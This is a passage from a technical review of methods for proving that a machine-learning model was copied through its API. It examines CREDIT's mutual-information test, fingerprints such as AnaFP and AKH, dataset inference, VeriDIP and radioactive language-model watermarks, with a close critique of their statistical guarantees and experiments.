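Shen and colleagues count too few affected terms, but they allow far too large a change in most of them. If a count drops from 55 to 54, the digamma function in the estimator changes by only 1/55. Fifty-five such changes in each space add up to about 2 in total, well below 96.7. C may therefore be large enough for ordinary data despite the mistake, but McDiarmid's inequality applies only if C is large enough for every possible set of pictures.

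Gorle and Weissman prove such a limit and explain that counting the affected terms is not enough. They treat the few pictures whose radius changes separately from the many whose count changes by one. For the second group, they add up the small changes in the digamma function. The total is at most a constant times (1 + ln n), so Shen and colleagues are right that C need only grow with the logarithm of n. But Gorle and Weissman's constant depends on the dimension of the embeddings.

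The dimension determines how many narrow cones, all with their tips at a given picture, are needed to fill the space around it. A line needs only two, one in each direction. If two pictures lie in the same cone, the one further from the tip is closer to the other picture than to the tip. So at most k pictures in each cone can have the tip among their k nearest neighbours.

Gorle and Weissman measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. With this distance, each corner of a cube is nearer to the centre than to any other corner, so there must be at least as many cones as corners. A cube in 1,024 dimensions has 2¹⁰²⁴ corners, a number with 309 digits. *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (2020) applies McDiarmid's inequality to a different estimator and also uses a lemma that involves the number of cones needed to cover the space.

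The guarantee is weak even when each embedding is a single number. Working through Gorle and Weissman's argument for this case, with k = 3 and 1,000 pictures, gives a C of about 760. With average scores of 0 and 2.29, an owner would need about 3.5 million pictures for a 5% limit on the error.

A better proof can't produce a useful constant for 1,000 pictures and 1,024 dimensions, because one picture can have a huge effect at that size. Suppose that both models place three pictures at almost the same central point. Each of the other 997 has a value of 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others, apart from tiny variations that are unrelated in the two models. In straight-line distance, each outer picture is about 1 away from the central pictures and about 1.41 away from the other outer ones. With k = 3, each outer picture's nearest neighbours in both spaces are the three central pictures,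 and the estimate is about 5.6 nats, close to its maximum.

If one central picture is replaced with another outer one, each outer picture has only two central neighbours left, so its third neighbour must be an outer picture. The other outer pictures are all almost equally far away, and tiny differences in distance determine which of them fall within the radius. The counts rise from 2 or 3 to around 30, and the estimate drops by more than 4 nats, to about 1.2. The proof allows a change of only 0.097 nats when one picture is replaced.

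Real embeddings will rarely look like this, but C still has to cover those that do. C would therefore have to be at least 4,000, which would put the limit on each error in the earlier calculation above 99.9%.

The owner could avoid the constant by splitting the pictures into separate random groups, estimating the mutual information in each group, and averaging the results. Each group's estimate lies within a known range, whatever the dimension, so Hoeffding's inequality (also behind the PROSE threshold) limits the error of the average. For groups of 100 pictures and k = 3, the range is about 7 nats wide. If the average scores were still 0 and 2.29, 57 groups would be enough for a 5% limit, and CIFAR-10 can supply the 5,700 pictures. But the highest possible estimate for a group of 100 is only 3.3 nats, which might change the scores, so the owner would need to measure them again.

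### Average scores and the threshold

Even with the constant corrected, the theorem would still depend on two premises about average scores. Shen and colleagues write that an independent model's average is below τ "by design", because its maker trained it independently, but their formula for τ doesn't ensure this. They also assume that a surrogate is close enough to the defended model for its average to be above τ. The theorem therefore assumes that τ separates the average scores of the two kinds of model, and proves only that a limited sample is unlikely to place a model on the wrong side.

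By analogy, suppose someone claims to tell sailors from farmers by whether they are taller than 175 cm. Measuring each person many times soon makes the chance of mistakenly putting someone on the wrong side of 175 cm tiny, but it doesn't show that sailors are taller than farmers.

If the premise about independent models is false, adding pictures makes a false accusation more likely. An honest competitor's classifier for the same ten classes can share at least 1.7 nats of information with the defended model. Suppose its average score is also 1.7 and τ is 1.145. With 22,500 pictures, the formula still gives a false-alarm limit of 5%, but the test will wrongly flag this competitor almost every time, because the score gets closer to 1.7 as the owner adds pictures.

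Shen and colleagues replace the independent model's average score with zero, which also requires the KSG estimator to be consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true value as the sample grows. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) noted that the estimator seemed to have no theoretical guarantees, even for unlimited samples. *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions* (2018) reports a later proof of consistency under certain assumptions and adds a bound on the bias for sufficiently large samples. Neither the proof nor the bound implies that 1,000 pictures are enough for embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

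Bias matters more for surrogates, because the estimator tends to underestimate strong dependence. Gorle and Weissman show that the estimator's results can agree closely with one another and still be wrong. In one test, with four numbers in each quantity, k = 5 and 8,000 examples, the true mutual information was 6.68 nats but the average estimate was 5.02.

In the main text, Shen and colleagues' theorem uses the true mutual information, I, to calculate γ₂, but their proof uses the average estimate, as McDiarmid's inequality requires. If an owner applied a threshold of 5.5 nats to Gorle and Weissman's example, the formula in the main text would limit the chance of a missed detection to 56%. But the estimates lie so close to 5.02 that practically all of them would be below the threshold, so the test would miss the dependence nearly every time.

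An owner can't calculate γ₂ in advance with either version, because it depends on how high the particular surrogate scores. Shen and colleagues nevertheless write that a query budget of 5,000 bounds both errors. A surrogate made with 5,000 queries might have an average score just above τ, and its γ₂ would then be close to 100%.

γ₁ covers only repeated tests of the same model, so a 5% limit does not apply to 100 innocent companies tested once each. If all their models have average scores above τ, the owner may accuse all 100. To get a limit that covers different innocent suspects, the owner would have to measure how average scores vary among independent models, as calibration does.

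## Tests across datasets, tasks and attacks

The error formula gives no useful limit for 1,000 verification images, so an owner's confidence in CREDIT has to come mainly from its experiments. Shen and colleagues tested it on images, graphs and text, but did not run every test on every kind of data.

| What they measured | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the defended model | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ENZYMES, PROTEINS | From 4.1 points lower to 1.5 points higher than without noise |
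| Separation of surrogates from independent models | CIFAR-10 | AUC of 100% |
| Separation after the copier disguises the surrogate | Not named | AUC of 100% |
| Separation of copied Word2Vec models | STSb, a set of sentence pairs | AUC of 100% |
| Running time | Two image networks | About 22 seconds per verification |

The CREDIT paper reports only accuracy for graph networks and CIFAR-100, so it gives no evidence that CREDIT can recognise a copied graph network or a copied CIFAR-100 model. It nevertheless describes the method as broadly applicable to vision, graphs and language.

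### Data, attacks and competing methods

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Shen and colleagues trained four common image networks on them: ResNet-50, VGG-16, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain 600 and 1,113 graphs. Each graph represents a protein as a few dozen linked nodes, and the network has to classify the whole graph. Shen and colleagues used four graph networks on these two datasets: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and SSGC.

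The attacker in these tests uses distillation or the random-query version of Knockoff Nets, and queries the target with images from the owner's training set, which a real attacker would rarely have. Surrogates trained with these images probably resemble the target more than surrogates trained with unrelated images would, which makes them easier to recognise. Shen and colleagues don't report separate AUCs for the two attacks, or the query budget behind them.

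The tests compare CREDIT with four earlier methods for images. Two of these, Backdooring and EWE, are watermarks. Backdooring trains the model to give random labels to secret inputs. EWE tries to entangle the watermark with the features the network uses for its real task, so that a copier picks up both. The other two, IPGuard and UAP, are fingerprints. IPGuard uses inputs close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change to the picture changes the predicted class. UAP looks for a single small disturbance that changes the model's answer on many pictures. For graphs, the comparison includes four watermarks.

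Shen and colleagues found no official code for any of the eight methods and wrote their own versions from the published descriptions. Some results suggest that these versions differ from the originals in important ways.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

On the two image datasets, CREDIT's noise lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. The ResNet, for example, falls from 80.48% to 79.90% on CIFAR-100. The watermarks lower accuracy more. With Backdooring, the DenseNet falls from 93.33% to 60.45% on CIFAR-10.

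The accuracy losses reported for the two fingerprints, 1.2 to 4.6 points for IPGuard and 3.1 to 23.1 points for UAP, are harder to understand, because taking a fingerprint should not change a model's accuracy. For IPGuard, Shen and colleagues write that they assigned random labels to the fingerprint points "for watermarking". If they then trained the model to give those labels, they turned the fingerprint into a watermark. In their original form, both methods would preserve accuracy perfectly, which CREDIT does not, so CREDIT's advantage in accuracy holds only against watermarks.

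The noise lowers accuracy more on ENZYMES, by 2.2 to 4.1 points, where the undefended models classify only 33% to 51% of graphs correctly. On PROTEINS, three of the four defended models score 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than the undefended ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that noise can help a network of limited capacity, but chance is a simpler explanation. They don't state how many runs they averaged or how many graphs they tested on, but the undefended models' accuracies are consistent with averages over three runs on a fifth of each collection, which is 120 ENZYMES graphs and 223 PROTEINS graphs. If those numbers are right, the gains amount to two or three PROTEINS graphs per run.

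SurviveWM, one of the competing watermarks, looks broken in this comparison. It leaves GraphSAGE with an accuracy of 10.3% on ENZYMES, which has six classes, and 38.7% on PROTEINS, which has two. Random guessing would give about 17% and 50%.

### Separating copies from independent models

To test verification, Shen and colleagues applied each method to a CIFAR-10 model, extracted surrogates from the protected version and trained independent models separately. The AUCs, in percent, are:

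| Network | CREDIT | UAP | IPGuard | EWE | Backdooring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100 | 52.47 | 40.74 | 51.24 | 58.64 |
| VGG | 100 | 67.28 | 61.11 | 62.96 | 51.85 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 72.22 | 67.90 | 48.77 | 74.07 |
| GoogLeNet | 100 | 79.63 | 50.62 | 62.35 | 80.25 |

Every surrogate scored higher than every independent model under CREDIT. None of the other methods separated the two groups nearly as well, but they use only the suspect model's answers, while CREDIT uses its embeddings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from mutual information and how much from the extra access.

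Shen and colleagues later added a comparison with MiSentry, a method for checking whether someone has tampered with a deployed model. Its AUCs range from 47.30% to 61.44%. MiSentry is a weak competitor because a fingerprint designed to reveal tampering doesn't have to survive the training of a new network.

AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the 100% AUC isn't evidence that CREDIT's formula gives a suitable one. To test the formula, Shen and colleagues would have to fix ρ and η, calculate τ and count the wrong verdicts, but they report no such count.

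### How many models the test included

Shen and colleagues write that they obtained "a large number of" surrogates and independent models. They don't state the number, but their AUCs give some indication of it.

An AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with a tie counted as half a pair. Nine models of each kind make 81 pairs, so every possible AUC is a multiple of 1/162. Of the 16 AUCs for the four competing methods, 15 are multiples of 1/162 to the printed precision. For example, Backdooring's 58.64% on ResNet is 95/162, and UAP's 79.63% on GoogLeNet is 129/162. The exception, 51.24%, is 0.01 percentage points from 83/162. Fewer than 2% of two-decimal percentages are multiples of 1/162, so this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

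The most natural explanation is that each network had nine surrogates and nine independent models, but this is an inference, and other combinations also fit, such as 9 and 18 models without ties. The four MiSentry results don't fit the pattern, so Shen and colleagues may have used a different set of models for them.

If there were nine independent models, finding no false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, by the calculation that Sun and colleagues use for PROSE. That limit falls to 8% if each of the four networks had its own nine independent models, making 36 in all, but stays at 28% if Shen and colleagues compared the same nine with all four networks. The same calculation applies to missed detections.

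A sample of nine can also easily miss an unusual kind of rival. Suppose that 5% of innocent models score as high as a copy, perhaps because their makers used the same training data as the owner. A random sample of nine would include no such models 63% of the time.

Small samples affect the competing methods' results too. A method that scored models at random would get an AUC between about 23% and 77% in 95% of experiments with nine models of each kind. Fourteen of the 16 results lie in that range, so the table gives little reason to prefer one of these methods to another.

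CREDIT's own result is very unlikely to be luck. If the scores had nothing to do with copying, all nine surrogates would outscore all nine independent models only once in 48,620 experiments. The two groups differ, but copying may not be the only difference between them. Shen and colleagues say they trained the independent models under "entirely different training configurations" but don't name the data. If those models had learned to recognise something other than the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a test that merely detected those classes in a suspect's embeddings could also reach 100%.

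The evidence is mixed on whether the independent models were CIFAR-10 classifiers. The one that shares only 0.05 nats with the target probably was not, but the competing methods check whether the suspect gives particular class labels, which makes little sense for a model with other classes. If all nine were accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers, each shared at least 1.7 nats with the defended model, and the gap between them and the surrogates was much narrower than the gap between 0.05 and 2.29. Publishing the 18 scores for each network would answer the question.

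### Disguised copies

A copier who expects CREDIT could try to make the surrogate's embeddings less like the target's. Shen and colleagues call this decorrelation and let the copier give up a certain amount of accuracy for it.

| Accuracy the copier may give up | Accuracy of the surrogate | Mutual information (nats) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.22% | 2.2887 | 100% |
| 3% | 73.01% | 2.2611 | 100% |
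| 5% | 71.82% | 2.2498 | 100% |
| 10% | 69.47% | 2.2023 | 100% |

The accuracies suggest that these attacks are not the worst case within each budget, although Shen and colleagues describe them that way. A copier who could give up 3% accuracy gave up only 0.2 percentage points, and one who could give up 10% gave up less than 4. A copier using the whole budget might have lowered the mutual information further. Shen and colleagues also don't explain how the attack works or what the copier knew about the verification, so another researcher could not repeat it.

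This attack failed in these tests. Its strongest version lowered mutual information by less than 4%, and no independent model tested scored as high as the disguised surrogates. It is still unknown how well CREDIT resists a copier who directly targets its estimator.

The language test is even smaller. Shen and colleagues trained Word2Vec on STSb, extracted copies and again found an AUC of 100%. They report a single mutual information value but do not say how many models they compared or how the independent ones scored. Word2Vec dates from 2013 and produces embeddings rather than text, so the test provides little evidence about language models that write answers, whose owners are now accusing competitors of extraction.

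### Running time

CREDIT takes about 22 seconds to verify either a VGG-16 or a ResNet-50. The competing methods take 73 to 83 seconds for the VGG-16 and 180 to 189 seconds for the ResNet-50, because Shen and colleagues include the time these methods spend training extra models. CREDIT needs extra models only if the owner calibrates its threshold.

CREDIT's preparation time of a thousandth of a second covers only the calculation of τ. It excludes the search for a suitable amount of noise, which requires a sample of the target's embeddings and a calculation for each candidate value.

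Fingerprint preparation times raise another question about the re-implementations, because two versions of UAP can hardly be doing the same computation. Shen and colleagues needed 5.7 seconds to prepare UAP for a ResNet-50. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, needed 4 hours and 55 minutes for a ResNet-18, a smaller network, because their version goes through the whole training set several times.

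Even so, the two groups agree on how well the fingerprints recognise distilled copies on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues report AUCs, averaged over the four networks, of 67.9% for UAP and 55.1% for IPGuard, while Yang and colleagues report 67.9% and 55.9%. The low scores in CREDIT's comparison therefore probably reflect a real difficulty that older fingerprints have with extraction, not just careless re-implementation.

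### AnaFP and the difference between theft and extraction

Yang and colleagues made these measurements while testing their own fingerprint, AnaFP. Like IrisFP and LiteGuard, it needs only the suspect's outputs. It starts from a training picture x that the owner's model classifies with high confidence, and finds the smallest change δ that makes the model switch to another class. The picture x + δ lies on the decision boundary, where a slight change to the model could restore the original label. AnaFP therefore goes further in the same direction and uses x + s·δ, with s greater than 1. A suspect matches on this picture if it gives the same wrong label as the owner's model, and it is judged to be pirated if it matches on a large enough share of such pictures.

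The choice of s involves the familiar conflict between missing copies and accusing innocent models. A larger s makes the wrong label more likely to survive in a copy, but also makes independent models more likely to give it. Yang and colleagues derive limits on both sides:

1 + 2ε / (c · ‖δ‖) < s < m / (2L · ‖δ‖)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. On the left, ε is the most that piracy can change the model's score for any class, and c is how steeply the owner's model comes to favour the new class beyond the boundary. On the right, m is the correct class's smallest lead in any independent model, and L is the fastest rate at which an independent model's scores can change.

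Suppose ‖δ‖ = 0.5, ε = 1, c = 8, m = 6 and L = 3. Then s must lie between 1.5 and 2. If one independent model has a lead of 3 instead of 6, the upper limit drops to 1, so no suitable s exists.

The limits m and L are meant to hold for every possible copy and every possible independent model, but Yang and colleagues estimate them from six of each. When they used cautious values, close to the worst among those models, they found no valid fingerprints. With medians they found 56, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957. But about half of the models do worse than the median, so the derivation still helps to place the fingerprints well but no longer guarantees that independent models will fail to match.

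The test set was much larger than CREDIT's appears to have been. Yang and colleagues used 120 pirated models and 120 independent ones, none of which had played a part in making the fingerprints. The independent image classifiers covered ten architectures and all did the same task as the owner's model. The overall AUC of 0.957 hides large differences between kinds of piracy:

| How the pirate made the copy | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
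|---|---|---|
| Pruning (removing some of the weights) | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Training on deliberately misleading inputs | 0.983 | 0.930 |
| Adding noise to the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.956 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.596 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.574 |

In the first five rows, the thief has the owner's weights and alters them. Only distillation resembles extraction through an API. AnaFP is far weaker against distillation, and on CIFAR-100 it is not much better than chance. Averaging the results across all the attacks can make a method look good at detecting extraction when it mainly detects altered weights.

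For distilled copies on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues also report error rates, which are more useful to an owner than an AUC. AnaFP caught 80% of the copies and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, 10 of them copies, the owner would catch 8 copies and wrongly accuse the makers of about 218 independent models.

### How a simple method compares

Yang and colleagues' comparison includes AKH, which Godinot and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Queries, Representation & Detection*. The owner collects inputs that their model misclassifies and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. This needs no optimisation, so AKH took 20 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP.

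AKH does worse than AnaFP when the pirate alters stolen weights. But for distilled copies on CIFAR-100, AKH has an AUC of 0.592, compared with 0.596 for AnaFP and 0.598 for UAP. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When the pirate prunes the model before distilling it, AKH has the highest AUC of all seven methods, 0.601. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AKH comes second for distilled copies, with 0.765 compared with AnaFP's 0.792.

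A new method should therefore have to beat this one. The comparison would be especially informative for CREDIT, because an owner could compute both scores for the same suspects. If shared mistakes separated stolen models from independent ones just as well, the owner would not need the embeddings.

### Embeddings and labels in the same test

*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with CREDIT, comes closer to measuring how much access to embeddings helps. It protects networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the articles in a citation network. The model's "signature" is a set of nodes near the decision boundary, where the model's two leading classes are almost tied or neighbouring nodes have different predicted classes.

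The owner then compares the suspect with the target on those nodes. If the owner has access to labels, the score is the share of nodes to which both models assign the same label. If the owner has access to embeddings, the score is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings, which is roughly how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other.

For each of seven data sets, Shen, Seraj and colleagues made 15 surrogates and 15 independent models, using the same five architectures for both groups. All the suspect models had to classify nodes from the owner's graph, so the independent models did the same task as the target. CITED's reported AUC is 100% on all seven data sets when it uses embeddings. When it uses labels, its AUC ranges from 75.70% on a network of photography products to 99.85% on CiteSeer, a citation network. Three watermarks, which also use labels,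 have AUCs between 16% and 71%.

Part of this gap comes from the attacks. In the embedding test, the copier trains the surrogate to reproduce the exact embeddings that the API returns. The surrogate's embeddings then lie close to the target's, while an independent model's can lie anywhere, so distance from the target's embeddings easily separates surrogates from independent models. A copier could defeat this test by shuffling the coordinates afterwards, but that would not defeat CREDIT's test. CREDIT's surrogates also had a harder task, since they learned only from the served model's outputs.

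This sample is also small. With no false alarms among 15 independent models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence and with a threshold fixed beforehand.

CITED also reports a measure that depends on the threshold, the area under the robustness–uniqueness curve (ARUC). At each of many possible thresholds, the researchers take the share of surrogates that the test catches or the share of independent models that it clears, whichever is smaller. ARUC is the average of these values. With embeddings, CITED's ARUC is only about 59% to 65% on the data sets where its AUC is 100%, so a perfect threshold exists, but many others in the range would cause errors. Before calculating ARUC, the researchers rescale the scores across all the models in the test, which an owner with one suspect could not do.

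CITED's tests also cast more doubt on the version of SurviveWM in CREDIT's comparison. On Cora, another citation network, a GCN with this watermark is 80.1% accurate, while one protected by GrOVe, a fingerprint, is 80.4% accurate. The tasks differ, but the watermark evidently doesn't have to make a graph network less accurate than guessing.

### What a demanding test would include

The choice of independent models matters most. A test of CREDIT should include many accurate classifiers for the owner's task, some trained on the owner's public data and some on other pictures of the same classes. It should also include models fine-tuned from the same public network as the target and models distilled from someone else's classifier. The last group would show whether CREDIT detects copying from this owner or only the effects of distillation.

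The surrogates should vary too. Some copiers should use images unlike the owner's training data, and query budgets should range from a few hundred upwards to show where detection starts to fail. The researchers should fix the threshold before they score any of these models, then publish every score and every wrong verdict.

Papers should also report how many copies the test catches when it accuses very few innocent models, because a test with a high AUC can still catch none. Suppose that 5% of innocent models score higher than every copy, and the rest score lower than every copy. The AUC is 0.95. But an owner who wants false alarms on at most 1% of innocent models has to set the threshold above every copy's score, so the test catches no copies.

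To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test 299 independent models and get no false alarms. For 0.1%, the limit that Sun and colleagues set for PROSE, they would need 2,995. Even with no false alarms, Yang and colleagues' 120 models could only have shown that the rate was below about 2.5%. These numbers hold only if the models are a random sample of the rival models an owner might accuse. Training one architecture 299 times with different random starting weights would not produce such a sample, because real rival models also differ in their data, training methods and the public models they start from.

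## Evidence from private training data and secret keys

Few owners can test hundreds of independent models or be sure that those models represent every rival. They can avoid much of this work by looking for something that an honest rival's model can't contain. An honest rival's bird classifier may be as accurate as the owner's and make many of the same mistakes, but it can't have learned from photographs that only the owner has or from a secret key that the owner drew at random. Evidence that a model learned from either would point to copying.

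### Examples the owner trained on

A classifier is usually surer about the examples it trained on than about new ones. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, use this to recognise copies. A surrogate learns from answers that reflect the owner's training data, so it should also be surer about the owner's private examples than about fresh ones of the same kind, even if its maker never saw either. The owner can check this on any suspect model that returns labels:

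1. Take a private example and add more and more random noise in one direction until the suspect model changes its answer. Record how much noise this took.
2. Repeat this in other directions until there are 30 such distances, which together indicate how far the example lies from the decision boundary.
3. Feed the distances into a small network that turns them into one score. The owner has already trained this network, using distances measured on their own model, to tell private examples from fresh ones.
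4. Score an equal number of fresh examples and compare the two groups' averages with a t-test, which gives a p-value.

If the p-value is below a chosen limit α, the verdict is "stolen". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", because the guarantee limits only false alarms. Maini and colleagues also tried finding the distances using the suspect's weights, but the noise method, which they call Blind Walk, usually gave stronger evidence.

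### The theory for a linear classifier

Maini and colleagues analyse a simple case in which they can calculate the gap exactly. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. Its input consists of a signal y·u, which reveals the label, and D noise values z with variance σ². Training a linear classifier takes one pass over m examples and adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The weights for the noise are then the sum of yᵢzᵢ over the training set.

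The margin is the classifier's output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right. For a fresh example it is

m·|u|² + y · (Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ) · z

For a fresh example, the second term averages zero because the example's noise is independent of the noise in the training set. For a training example, the sum includes that example's own noise. Multiplying this noise by itself gives |z|², which averages Dσ². The average margin is therefore Dσ² larger on training examples than on fresh ones, regardless of the size of the training set.

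The gap is hard to detect from a single example. With D = 900 and m = 50,000, the gap is 900σ², but the margin of one example has a standard deviation of about 6,700σ². Maini and colleagues calculate that a guess about whether one example was in the training set would be right only 52.6% of the time. If the owner compares the average margin of all 50,000 training examples with that of 50,000 fresh ones, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 42σ². A threshold halfway between zero and the gap then gives the wrong answer with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

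That figure requires the owner to show the suspect the entire training set. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, work out the false-alarm rate when the owner uses only k private examples:

1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For k = 10 and the same D and m, the rate is 44%. Requiring a larger gap could reduce it to 5%, but the owner would then catch only about 9% of copies. Szyller and colleagues also show that D can't be large if the signal is weak, because the noise would ruin the classifier's accuracy. For D = 10, the false-alarm rate is 31% even with 10,000 private examples.

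### The reported confidence

Deep networks memorise more than this linear classifier does, and the experiments gave much better results than the formula would suggest. These are Maini and colleagues' p-values for Blind Walk with ten private examples:

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned from the owner's weights | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
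| Distilled using the owner's training data | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Extracted from probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Extracted from labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent | 0.675 | 1 |

Maini and colleagues report that fewer than 50 examples are enough to meet a 1% false-alarm limit under most of the attacks they tried. The evidence is weakest for extraction through an API, where ten examples are not enough on CIFAR-100.

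The smallest p-values need some caution. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 examples into two groups of ten, so even a perfect separation of ten private examples from ten fresh ones would occur by chance once in 184,756 tests. A single test can give a smaller p-value only if it assumes the scores follow a bell curve. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times with new random samples and combined the results with a harmonic mean, which gives small values the most weight, so the p-values reported for ten examples can draw on many more than ten.

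### An innocent model that failed the test

The table includes only one independent model for each data set. Szyller and colleagues noticed that the makers of this control model had trained it on the same pictures that the test used as fresh examples. Such a model would be more confident on the fresh examples than on the private ones, which makes it look as though it was not stolen.

They therefore split the CIFAR-10 training pictures at random into two halves of 25,000. They trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other, and used the official test pictures as fresh examples. They did the same with CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over five runs with ten private examples each:

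| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 87% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 87% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| Independent, trained on the fresh examples | 64% | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The test accuses the innocent model in the second row with great confidence on CIFAR-10. Using more private examples made the false accusation stronger.

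Szyller and colleagues also offer a theorem that, under certain conditions, two deep networks of the same design trained on different samples from one source have similar average margins. They conclude that the test will flag an independent network as stolen at least half the time. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test compares two groups of examples on the same suspect model. If both groups come from the same source and the suspect's maker used neither, the model's margins on the two groups should not differ systematically, and two networks with similar margins could equally well both pass the test.

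The false alarms in the experiment must then come from something else. Perhaps CIFAR-10's training and test pictures differ slightly, or the small scoring network learned to recognise the particular examples. Szyller and colleagues trained that network on more data and then tried a larger network, but the false alarms remained, and they call the problem open. It would probably be worse for an owner, because photographs collected for training last year and those taken this year can differ in season, camera or subject, and an innocent model may classify one group more easily.

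The test also misses copies. Szyller and colleagues simulated a thief who steals the training data and trains on deliberately altered versions of the images, which teaches the model to withstand small changes. Because the noise method measures this resistance, the p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, and the verdict was inconclusive. The thief's model also became less accurate, dropping from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Adding more noise during verification didn't help the owner. Szyller and colleagues argue that someone copying through an API could use the same method, but they tested only the thief with the data.

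### VeriDIP and the examples that leak most

Each test also reveals private examples to the suspect's operator, which may not be allowed if the examples are medical records. In *VeriDIP*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) try to reveal fewer examples. They replace the distance to the boundary with a membership test, which uses the suspect's answer to infer whether an example was in the training data. This takes one query per example, compared with hundreds for Blind Walk.

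The fingerprint F is the share of private examples that the membership test labels as training data minus the share of fresh examples that it labels that way. For n examples of each kind, the p-value is

1 − Φ( F·√n / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the guesses in the two groups. Suppose that the membership test labels 60% of private examples and 45% of fresh ones as training data. With 200 of each, the p-value is about 0.1%. With ten of each, it is 25%.

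Hu and colleagues then choose the private examples instead of drawing them at random. They train 100 shadow models, each on a random half of the data, and look for examples that a model predicts much better when it has trained on them. An odd-looking photograph of a horse is more useful here than a typical one, since a model that never saw it will probably get it wrong. These are the numbers of private examples the owner had to reveal to recognise an extracted model at a 1% limit, using the stronger of two membership tests:

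| Data | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 5 |
| Fashion photographs | 75 | 5 |
| Census records | 800 | 6 |
| Health records | 2,500 | 28 |

The models trained on census and health records barely memorise their training data. They are only about one percentage point more accurate on it than on new data, compared with 12 points for CIFAR-10, which is why random examples reveal so little.

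The test conditions favored the method, because Hu and colleagues gave their copiers 40% of the owner's private training set. A copier who never had those examples would probably produce a surrogate with weaker traces of them. The formula also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is crude for five examples in each group. The independent models' average p-values were well above the 1% limit, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often a single test of such a model fell below it.

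### Letting chance choose

The t-test in dataset inference would be better justified if private and fresh examples differed only in whether the owner had trained on them. An owner can arrange this by shuffling a private collection, training on a random half and holding back the rest. An innocent model's behaviour can't depend on which half the owner picked, even if a rival bought the whole collection from the same supplier and trained the model on it. But the owner loses half of the training data and has to fit the scoring network on other examples.

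A secret key provides the same kind of random choice without requiring the owner to give up data. The owner draws a key at random, uses it to watermark the served model's answers, and later checks whether the suspect model's answers match this key better than other keys that could have been drawn. This works only if the watermark survives extraction.

Jia and colleagues addressed that difficulty for classifiers with entangled watermarks, the EWE method in CREDIT's comparison. A network can learn an ordinary watermark using parts that aren't needed for anything else. Entangled training pushes the network to represent watermarked and normal inputs similarly, so that both depend on the same parts. Maini and colleagues count EWE among the watermarks that had survived extraction but reduced the model's performance.

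A language model's answers can themselves carry the watermark. Before each new token, the program feeds the key and the last few tokens into a function whose output looks random, and uses that output to select half of the vocabulary. It then raises the probability of the tokens in that half. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can count the tokens that came from the selected halves. Other schemes use the key to make the random choice between likely tokens, so that each token keeps its usual probability when averaged over all keys.

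*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) traces the next step to 2020 work on images by Sablayrolles and colleagues. They found that a model trained on subtly marked pictures kept a measurable trace of the mark, even when only 1% of the pictures had it, and they called such data radioactive. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same happens when a language model trains on another model's watermarked text.

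Their test for an API counts preferred tokens in the suspect's answers. It counts only positions where the preceding tokens also occur in the teacher's watermarked text, because a surrogate could have learned the watermark's preferences only from those contexts, and it counts each combination once. With 10,000 such positions, a model not trained on the teacher's text would produce about 5,000 preferred tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,150 would be three standard deviations higher, and a count at least that high occurs by chance in about one in 740 tests. The test is weaker when the watermark depends on more preceding tokens, because exact combinations then recur less often.

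### Why the rank of a random key is valid evidence

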